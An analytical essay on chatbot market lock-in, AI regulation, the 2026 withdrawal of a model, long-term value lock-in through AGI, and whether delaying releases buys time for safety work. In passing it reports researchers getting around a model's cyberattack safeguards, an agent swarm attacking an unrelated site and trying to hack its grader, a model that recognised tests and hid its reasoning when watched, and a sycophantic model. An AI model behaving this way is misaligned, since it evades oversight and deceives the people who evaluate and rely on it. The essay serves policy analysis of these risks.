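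A lead this large would have drawn in nearly everybody by now if chatbots worked like the technologies in Arthur's model, but Claude went from 1.3% of Americans' daily chatbot app use in December 2025 to 16.6% in July 2026, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). News events caused part of the rise. In February Anthropic, which makes Claude, advertised it as free of adverts just as ChatGPT was starting to show them. Weeks later Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI made its own Pentagon deal, and some of its users joined a "QuitGPT" movement, as TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026) describes. Claude's share of app users had fallen to 14.4% by August, but users who can leave within weeks over a news story, and come back, are not locked in.

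The likely reason is that one person's use of a chatbot does little to make it more useful to others. More users bring in money and feedback, which a developer can spend on better models, but Google has plenty of both from its other products. An early start has not protected weaker products either. Perplexity launched within weeks of ChatGPT, and visits to it fell by 27% in the year to September 2026. Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine before Google had released one, yet its Copilot app lost 84% of its American daily users between March and July 2026.

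Gemini's rise owes a lot to Google building it into Android phones, the Chrome browser and its search engine. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* reports that, in a survey of people who used a built-in assistant, as many named Gemini as ChatGPT, and attributes this to what phones offer by default. Google is close to the owner in Katz and Shapiro's model who can afford to win customers later. Being early has probably given ChatGPT a valuable habit among users and a famous name, and Sensor Tower (2026) found that it reached a billion monthly app users faster than any app before it. But ChatGPT's early start has not kept competitors out, so a rich company that releases a few months late risks losing some customers but not the whole market.

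### What a user loses by leaving

Most people still rely on a single chatbot. Apptopia found that 86% of American users did so in the second quarter of 2026, counting only apps they opened at least five times in a month. Looser measures show more people using several chatbots. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *New Data* that 20% of users had at least two apps by the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier.

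Apptopia also compared the time people spent on their first chatbot in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a second. In three of the four pairings, they spent more time on the first one afterwards. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time on ChatGPT. The increases could reflect loyalty to the first chatbot, but people who have just found new uses for chatbots may be using all of them more.

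Memory can make it harder to switch chatbots. ChatGPT stores facts about its users and can draw on their past conversations, so somebody who has spent a year explaining a job or an illness to it would have to start again elsewhere. But a list of facts is easy to copy. Since March 2026 Anthropic has offered a prompt that asks a person's old chatbot to summarize what it has stored. The person can then paste the summary into Claude. Like Honeywell's program for running IBM software, this adapter doesn't need the leading firm's consent. Assistants built into phones may be harder to match. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #173* that Apple kept its new version of Siri out of the European Union because EU law would require it to give rival assistants the same access to users' data. Apple objects on security grounds, though it also has an obvious commercial reason.

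OpenAI is building stronger ties with companies. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) lists 16 partners whose products people can use with their ChatGPT subscription, and 32 whose software a business can buy with money it has already committed to spend on OpenAI. A business that has not yet spent all of that money has a reason to stay. But so far OpenAI has not kept its early lead among businesses. Okta, which manages staff logins for companies, found that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business accounts in March 2026 and in monthly users a month later. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had about a third of the business market and OpenAI a quarter in a survey by Menlo Ventures, which is an investor in Anthropic.

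### The design underneath

People who move from ChatGPT to Claude change supplier but keep much the same technology, because nearly all leading chatbots are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer works out how each word in a passage relates to the others by doing a huge number of multiplications at once. Many earlier language models read one word after another, so they would leave most of a modern chip idle.

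In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available computers and software, rather than because they are better. Her main example is neural networks, the family that includes transformers. Researchers had the basic method for training them by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, turned out to suit the arithmetic. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. Hooker feared that the next good idea might fail for lack of suitable hardware, because chip makers were tailoring their products to the networks that had already succeeded, and a new chip cost $30–80 million and took two or three years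 to develop.

Since then the transformer's advantage has grown. A new design now has to compete with models that have had years of tuning and enormous training budgets, much as untried reactors had to compete with light water. But designers can also change a transformer piece by piece. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 released Jamba, which replaces many of the transformer's layers with a mechanism that needs less computation and runs on the same chips, as a better locomotive can run on the old gauge. A design that needed different chips might be safer or more capable, but nobody can find out without spending a great deal.

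AI developers depend on Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, partly because of its software. Programmers have been writing for its CUDA system since 2007, and moving a program to another chip can mean rewriting and retuning it. The largest companies can afford this. Google trains Gemini on chips of its own design, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Microsoft introduced a new chip for running models in January 2026, according to *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer. The same issue carries a report that China was letting three of its technology companies buy more than 400,000 Nvidia chips, although the government wants a home-grown industry. So each user can leave Nvidia without waiting for the others, but a university laboratory could hardly afford to.

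Spending on data centres is a different sort of commitment. In November 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, put the company's planned spending on computing at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Meta forecast in January 2026 that it would spend $115–135 billion on infrastructure that year. In 2025, developers in the United States had plans for 97 gigawatts of gas-fired power specifically for data centres, up from 4 gigawatts in 2024.

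These commitments tie the companies and their lenders to selling a great deal of AI for years, which gives them a strong reason to oppose any rule that would reduce its use. They do not tie anyone to a particular chatbot, because if one company failed, another could rent its chips. Zvi noted in June that chip rents were rising because demand exceeded supply.

### Taking a model away

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT. Many users wanted GPT-4o back. Some had built their work around it, and others missed its warm manner and regarded it as a companion. Within about a day, Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers.

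In 2026 OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It gave two weeks' notice, said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and removed it on 13 February. People protested and signed petitions, but this time the company did not give way. The 0.1% probably understates how many people liked the model, because most users no longer had it as an option, and it could still mean several hundred thousand people. Critics had accused GPT-4o of flattering its users, and lawsuits blamed it for encouraging delusions and suicide. As with saccharin, how attached people were to the product did not show whether it was safe.

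The US government forced a more abrupt withdrawal in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June the company received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both versions for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure presumably counts everyone who could have chosen the model, since it had been available for only three days.

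The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several less capable models found the same weaknesses and every model tested could write the same code. According to Zvi, the administration complained that Anthropic's chief executive had not taken the problem seriously enough when officials called.

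Most customers could switch to another model. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked highest on a widely used index among the models still available. The defenders using Mythos had no close substitute, because Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Some of them were the first to regain access, when the government approved a set of American organisations on 26 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to consider whether they would need to check their own users' nationality.

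Most of the pressure to restore Fable came from Anthropic, which sent staff to Washington to meet officials the following Monday. Zvi mentions a website where people could post what Fable had meant to them and buy souvenirs, whereas people wrote to Congress about saccharin. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models.

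The episode is good evidence that a government can withdraw a new model in an evening if one company controls it and older models can do most of the same work, but it is weak evidence about withdrawing chatbots altogether. The closest test of that came in spring 2023, when Italy's data-protection authority forced ChatGPT offline for about four weeks. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, apparently in part because people got round the block.

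*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 38% of employed American adults use chatbots at work and 44% of all American adults use ChatGPT. That makes well over 100 million ChatGPT users, many more than the number of Americans who regularly used saccharin in 1977, so far more people would notice losing it.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Around the time Fable went offline, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which it said was nearly as good at programming as Opus 4.8. An order like the one of 12 June could not have reversed that release, because a government could make websites take the files down and forbid companies to sell access, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

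The repair to Fable would not have worked on an open-weight model either. Anthropic runs its new filter on its own computers, where it checks requests before the model answers. People who run an open-weight model can leave out any such filter, and with some further training they can usually stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. A developer that finds a fault can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it.

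Other kinds of release can have lasting effects too, since rivals may learn from a product or train their own models on its answers, but the owner keeps control of the model unless somebody steals it. How much this difference matters depends on what the model can do. Most open models fall out of use when better ones appear, but one that could really help somebody make a dangerous virus would still be dangerous after that.

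### Laws that arrived after the users

When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by their purpose. Companies that made software for screening job applicants would face strict duties, while chatbot makers would mostly have to ensure that users knew they were talking to a machine. ChatGPT fitted this scheme badly because people could use it for almost anything. Governments had begun discussing general-purpose systems before its release, but its popularity made them a central issue. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to regulate the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn, partly to protect young European AI companies, but the final law of 2024 required developers to document their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and reduce them.

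Wide use therefore made the law stricter, the opposite of what adoption momentum would predict. It helped that the law was only a draft at the time. Existing products still got some protection. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Systems in high-risk uses such as hiring are largely exempt if they go on sale before the rules for them begin, unless their makers change them significantly. This is a milder version of the exemption Congress gave to old chemicals in 1976.

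The EU has since postponed those high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. Dozens of large European companies had asked for a pause, so businesses that depend on AI did have some influence. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, which was true. A later start also lets more systems qualify for the exemption. The duties that ChatGPT inspired still began on time.

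California took 34 months from ChatGPT's release to pass SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its governor had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. The newsletter Transformer questions why anyone should expect binding rules within a year when a fairly light law took almost three. That is a fair point about legislatures, but officials can evidently move quickly with powers they already have. The June order came three days after the model's release, and the same month the government got OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to TechCentral. ChatGPT's users don't seem to have caused the delay in California, since the opposition came mainly from developers and investors.

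AI companies may find it harder than Uber did to get their users to defend them. Gottfried and colleagues found that about two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too fast, while only 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users of chatbots, yet they are more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society. According to Apptopia, a Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their area, more than would oppose a nuclear power plant. The industry is spending money to change public opinion. Google and Meta have funded a California political group that started with $10 million, and Meta spent $6.4 million in two months on advertisements presenting data centres as a source of jobs.

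The backlash has not clearly reduced AI use. Daily use of chatbot apps in the United States fell for three months in a row in the summer of 2026, to 13.9% below its May peak, but schools and universities were on holiday for much of that time, and the people who kept using the apps spent longer on them.

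## Could early choices about AI last for centuries?

Lock-in usually ends because something better comes along, a new generation takes over, or a shock breaks up the old arrangement. Facebook drew people away from MySpace, and British railways gave up their small coal wagons only after a world war and nationalisation. Some researchers think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could stop lock-in from ending in any of these ways, so that choices people make in the next few decades would still bind their descendants thousands of years later. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines AGI as AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can.

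### Why past rulers failed

Many rulers have wanted to keep their societies unchanged. The grant-maker Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, lists the obstacles they faced. Rulers die and their heirs want other things, and each generation replaces the one before it. No government has been able to watch everything its people do, and droughts and shortages upset its plans. Elected governments also tend to want improvement more than permanence. Karnofsky thinks technology could weaken all of these obstacles. AI systems need not age, they could monitor far more than any police force, and a society that had already made most possible inventions would have less to gain from change.

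Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, cites past purges as evidence that people in power try to entrench themselves. Several of these attempts failed after the ruler died or was overthrown. Mary I of England burned Protestants, but within a few years of her death Elizabeth I had outlawed the Catholic Mass. Stalin's successor denounced him three years after his death. Pol Pot told his party to purify itself in 1978, and a Vietnamese invasion drove him from power early the next year. One purge in the essay did have a lasting effect. A crusade that began in 1209 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. These cases suggest that it has been easier to wipe out a belief than to preserve one.

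### Storing a constitution and enforcing it

The best-known argument for very long lock-in is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They count a feature of society as locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has dropped sharply. This definition includes a dictator who could change course but never will, as well as situations that are too hard for people to leave.

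As MacAskill retells the argument, one country, company or alliance dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI that understands the document and aims to enforce it. It then puts the AGI in charge of the army and police, and stores copies of its weights in several places.

Storing the data is the easiest part. Suppose three copies each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption in any year, and once a year a machine replaces any copy that disagrees with the other two. The original is lost only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year, which would happen about once in 330,000 years. With five copies, at least three would have to be corrupted in the same year, which would happen about once in 100 million years. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, which might be roughly true of natural decay but would not be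 true of sabotage.

The AGI must also have the goals its makers intended, since exact copying preserves mistakes. Nobody can yet guarantee this for today's much simpler systems. Even an AGI with the intended goals might drift from them as it learned, so the plan includes periodically reloading the original to check its successors. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of the American founders James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant. But the original would know nothing of what had happened since it was saved, and learning about it might change its goals. The enforcers could brief a fresh copy for each case and then discard it, which would limit the drift but give great influence to whoever did the briefing.

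AI would differ most from earlier tools of power in how it could enforce rules. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI soldiers that obeyed only the constitution would remove that check. MacAskill thinks rulers might not even need to threaten anybody, because they could design the preferences of the AI systems that made up most of the population, and perhaps those of human children too. AI enforcement requires people to hand over nearly all armed force, which they could decline to do while they still had the choice.

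### Rivals

The remaining premise is that no outsider can overthrow the arrangement. Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the threat to it that technology is least likely to remove, because governments with advanced AI could still attack one another.

Assadi argues that competition may prevent anyone from choosing the future. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same area of land, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though probably few would have chosen it. Assadi names three things that could stop this from happening again: a world government, strong agreements among many states, or weapons and terrain that favour defenders so heavily that each society can ignore its neighbours.

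If competition will decide the future unless there is a world government, strong agreements or a lasting defensive advantage, the chance that it does is at least the chance that none of the three comes about. Suppose somebody gives a world government a 40% chance, strong agreements 40% if there is no world government, and a lasting defensive advantage 40% if there is neither. The chance of none is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. To get it below 5%, that person would need to raise each figure to about 63%. Assadi recommends no particular figures, but by this calculation a person would need a lot of confidence in these developments to rule out a future nobody chose.

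However, competition could also lead to a permanent outcome that nobody designed. Karnofsky suggests that it might predictably favour whichever beings work hardest and fight best, until they fill the galaxy.

Supporters of the lock-in argument reply that rivalry could end in several ways. Karnofsky thinks that developing AGI a few months before anyone else might give a country the equivalent of several centuries' lead in science. MacAskill argues that settled star systems might be so easy to defend that their first owners could keep them indefinitely. An auction of star systems would then favour whoever was richest at the time. All of this rests on guesses about weapons that do not exist. Castles and trenches also gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually overcame them.

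### From ten years to ten thousand

MacAskill describes how a government could last indefinitely without planning that far ahead, through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for ten years use the time to secure the next twenty, then use those to secure forty more, and so on. Ten such periods add up to 10,230 years. If each has a one-in-ten chance of failure, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving them all, and its chance keeps shrinking after that. If the risk starts at one in ten and halves with every period, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. With a steady 1% risk each year, it would almost certainly fall within a thousand years. The argument therefore depends on the yearly risk falling continually, and no government in history has managed that for long.

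MacAskill thinks other technologies could also help protect a regime or ideology from losing its hold. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have staffed the army and the Politburo with the copies. People who learned to edit their own brains might make themselves permanently certain of a religion or loyal to a party. Technology might also approach a limit, leaving few new inventions to upset anyone's plans.

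In the essay, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value, roughly how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. Most of that fall would come from causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. The figure is a personal judgement, not a calculation, and it implies that about two-thirds of the variance will remain in 2100.

### Earlier predictions of permanence

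People have often been wrong about what would last. The Nazis promised a thousand-year empire, but it lasted twelve years. In 1989 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama suggested that liberal democracy had permanently prevailed over rival ideologies. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares that claim with an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and objects that Amodei describes democracy as fragile at length and then imagines AI making it permanent.

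In 1787 the future president John Adams wrote that America's new institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years". After more than two centuries, that still looks possible. MacAskill suggests that the founders' values could last much longer if the United States built them into AGI. But the constitution drafted in 1787 also protected slavery, and it took a civil war to end it.

MacAskill answers that a long history of change does not prove that change will continue, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks lock-in is impossible, but it doesn't show that lock-in is near. Such forecasts have a poor record, which is a good reason to give this one a modest probability.

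In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that things that last a long time keep the same values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values change. Software can also last indefinitely, but it decays as the systems around it change. Finnveden and his co-authors have a partial answer, because nobody has tried to preserve a firm's values by checking them against an exact original, though nobody has done this with an AI system yet either. Karnofsky finds long-term lock-in plausible but calls it a weak point in his argument that this century is unusually important.

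### Chatbots and their users

Researchers can't run an experiment that lasts centuries, but they can look for small feedback effects now. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied one in which a language model learns opinions from its users, repeats them with authority, and learns them again from the people it has convinced.

Their mathematical model has many users and one AI, all estimating an unknown number. Each user repeatedly takes imperfect measurements and also receives the AI's estimate, which combines the estimates of all the users. Users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, so they count their own measurements again. λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means counting the other's confidence as much as one's own. With *N* − 1 users, each trip from the users to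 the AI and back multiplies the old evidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If that product is 0.9, the echoes fade and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is 1.1, the echoes grow, and after 50 trips the earliest evidence counts about 117 times over. New measurements can't outweigh it, so the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong number. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

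A chatbot with a billion users may be further from the threshold than its size suggests, because people and AI systems tend to give each member of a large crowd less weight. If the AI averaged its users, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the product would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. The model also leaves out conversation between users, fact-checking, and anything the AI learns from sources other than people.

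Qiu and colleagues next ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played members of the public. Each started with an opinion on one of four topics, such as whether population decline would be good for young people, taken from a Reddit debating forum. In every round, another copy of the model, posing as an expert, summarised the group's opinions, and the members revised theirs according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the expert. On a scale from 0 to 1 between opposite extreme views, the groups finished near 0.1 or 0.9. In a run about the legacy of Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the American judge, a group that began evenly divided moved to around 0.9 after 200 rounds. This shows that the loop can work with opinions in ordinary language. But the group never received new evidence, and language models told to trust an expert may change their opinions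 more easily than people do.

The third part of the study used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. It measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend in variety bent downwards at each of the three switches to a newer model version that could be tested. The study then followed the most active 1% of users across these switches. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance.

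Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops happened. A new version might have drawn a narrower range of questions because it answered differently, without having learned anything from its users. People's messages to a chatbot are also an imperfect guide to what they believe.

Later work makes some narrowing more believable, but not lock-in. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers rated stories written with ideas from a language model as more creative individually but more alike as a set. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites a rise of nearly 70%, after prolonged use of a model, in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

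Models that adapt to each person might help. In the simulations of *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), more personal models preserved more variety in people's writing. But Qiu and colleagues think personalisation would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. None of these effects is close to the lock-in of a whole civilisation. WildChat users could still read a newspaper or talk to a neighbour, and nobody has shown that their opinions would resist contrary evidence.

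### Where the release date matters

Much of the argument about AGI has little to do with public release. A government or company could use a powerful system internally to strengthen its position, and postponing the release would leave everyone else without one. If a few months' lead amounted to centuries of scientific progress, control of the weights would matter far more than the release date. Releasing the weights openly would make it harder for one group to monopolise the technology, but it would also give the technology to people who wanted to entrench themselves, and nobody could undo the release.

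Timing matters more if people lose control gradually. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes "gradual disempowerment", in which businesses and governments hand work and decisions to AI until people only approve what it does. In its hypothetical example, a hammer manufacturer could replace its production workers, then its managers and sales team. Each change might be reversible at first, but less so once the former staff had lost their skills and competitors had cut their prices. A later release would postpone this, but would change the outcome only if people used the time to decide which jobs and powers to keep. One developer's delay would achieve little if a rival sold the same thing.

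In Qiu's model, the threshold depends only on the number of users and the two weights, not on the release date. But once the threshold is passed, the earliest evidence counts most, so a chatbot that people began consulting after years of research on a new disease would entrench a better answer than one that arrived in the first month. Since a billion people already use chatbots, the more practical choice is how often to retrain them on users' opinions. Even ending that retraining might not be enough. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models an AI that never learns from anybody but rewrites the messages people send one another, and its bias still grows as they exchange views.

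A very long delay could itself lead to lock-in. MacAskill has proposed that humanity spend a long time, perhaps centuries, debating its values before doing anything irreversible, with institutions strong enough to limit competition in the meantime. Hanson objects that a central power able to do this might lock in its own values. An authority that could hold back every developer in the world for decades might have that power, unlike a company that holds back a model for three months.

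## Why would delaying a release buy time for safety work?

A developer that holds back a finished model usually says it needs the time to make the model, or the world, safer. This reasoning has five premises. The delay has to postpone the date when a dangerous ability becomes widely available. There has to be useful safety work to do in the meantime, and people have to do it. Rivals must not release an equivalent model during the delay. And the safety gain has to exceed the benefits that people go without while they wait. Most of these are matters of degree, so people can waste half of a delay and still gain from the rest. But if a rival releases an equivalent model the day after the delay begins, or nobody does the work, the delay does not improve safety.

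### What each kind of delay postpones

A developer can postpone training a model, using it in the company's own work, selling access to the public, or publishing the weights.

The case for delay is simplest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because publication can't be reversed. While the weights are private, criminals have to get past the developer's filters, and the developer can close their accounts. If no equivalent model is openly available, each month of delay gives criminals one less month with a copy that lacks these safeguards.

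Delaying public release also keeps a model from customers who would misuse it, but the model still exists. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an article for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) points out that AI companies have poor security, so spies or criminals could steal their methods even if the companies never released anything dangerous.

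The developer can also use the model privately to build a better one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it can increasingly help build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives this process, called recursive self-improvement, as one of two reasons for slowing down. A company that kept a model from the public for a year but used it in research might finish the year with a far more capable one. Withholding the model could even bring the next one sooner, because computers that would have served customers would be free for research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest almost the opposite, a rule that companies spend perhaps 70% of their computing power on running models for customers.

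Limiting internal use of new models seems to buy more time than postponing a training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of two measures that Anthropic announced in November. Lifland's median estimate is that if a company waited 14 days before using each new model to improve future ones, and kept doing this while AI took over AI research, AI would become able to do all of that research about two weeks later. Postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

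A six-week delay can set progress back by only a few days because researchers keep finding better methods during the wait and can use them afterwards. The run Anthropic postponed was also for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. That stage now takes up much less of the work. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that pretraining would fall from 67% of the computing power OpenAI and Anthropic use in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. Lifland's figures are only a rough guide because they come from a simulation of hypothetical events and compare a repeated wait with a single one. Still, they suggest that a long delay to one step can have little effect if the work around it continues.

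Postponing training altogether leaves nothing to steal or to use in research. It also leaves safety researchers with nothing new to study.

### Is there useful work to do?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published a letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, so that companies and independent experts could agree on shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but nobody heeded it, as Chip.pl's *Rozwój AI musi zwolnić* (2026) recalls. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, had argued in December 2022 that people who feared AI were too quick to dismiss the idea of slowing it. She said that a race makes no sense if the winner also loses, and pointed out that societies had held back other technologies,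 such as human cloning.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because there was little to do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Amodei compares studying them for safety to learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria".

By September 2026, safety researchers had far more to study. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task, and tried to hack the program that graded them. This attack is Amodei's second reason for slowing down. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months, but thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if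 researchers used it well. Amodei proposes pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says companies would use the time to train models more carefully and test them for longer. Researchers would work on alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend) and interpretability (finding out what happens inside models).

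Amodei is probably right that researchers can learn more from a model that deceives people than from one that can't. But the signatories of the 2023 letter mainly wanted rules, and people can write rules, train inspectors and improve security before an alarming model exists. California took a long time to pass even a fairly light law, so an earlier start might have helped, although six months would not have been long. The type of work also affects which delay makes sense. Researchers need the model to study its behaviour, so a developer would have to train it, hold it back and give its safety researchers access. Writing a law or protecting a power station doesn't require the model.

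The AI Futures Project thinks a year or two is far too short. Lifland argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, even if AI helped with the safety research. Amodei (2026) is more hopeful, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks very small. Zvi complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The main question is how hard alignment will be for systems more capable than any that exist, and nobody can answer it yet.

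A delay too short to solve the problem might still give governments time to negotiate. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China, resuming only if the talks fail. Häggström (2026) also wants a stop, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* compares the industry to somebody driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow down to 85.

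Delaying a release is more useful if developers can detect dangers in time, and they rely on tests for that. Those tests are becoming harder to trust. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript from a careers charity, outside testers found that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was in a test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. Running the same tests for longer would not show whether such a model was safe, but researchers could use the extra time to devise better tests.

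### Will people do the work?

A developer could waste a delay, as the experts who studied leaded petrol wasted the break in its sales in 1925, or use it to make its model more profitable.

Anthropic has given some evidence of using its recent training delay for safety work. It said it had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). But outsiders have trouble checking such statements. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Even an honest company would find that hard to decide, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell.

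Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this, but Zvi reports that evaluators are not getting everything the promise implied, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to spend, for example, 25% of their computing power on work whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. Auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used this computing power to improve its products would be giving the improvements to its competitors. But some safety work, such as research on stopping hackers, may be dangerous to publish.

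Governments and other businesses would also have to do much of the work, and a developer that delays a release can't make officials use the extra time. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

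### How long before others catch up?

A developer can postpone the spread of a dangerous ability only until somebody else offers it. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that this always happens fairly soon. The cost of matching a given level of performance falls rapidly once one developer has reached it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing centre can often be done on a good laptop only a couple of years later.

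Toner asks what would happen to nuclear controls if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could start by watching large enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. According to an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, existing nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that inspectors can watch.

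Toner therefore recommends making good use of the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears at a leading developer and when it becomes widely available. During that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Water and power companies could strengthen their computer systems, and security firms could build the newest models' abilities into the software that protects everyone else. To prepare for biological attacks, governments could require firms to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and pay for vaccines that work against many viruses. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already urged this kind of preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), partly because limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it.

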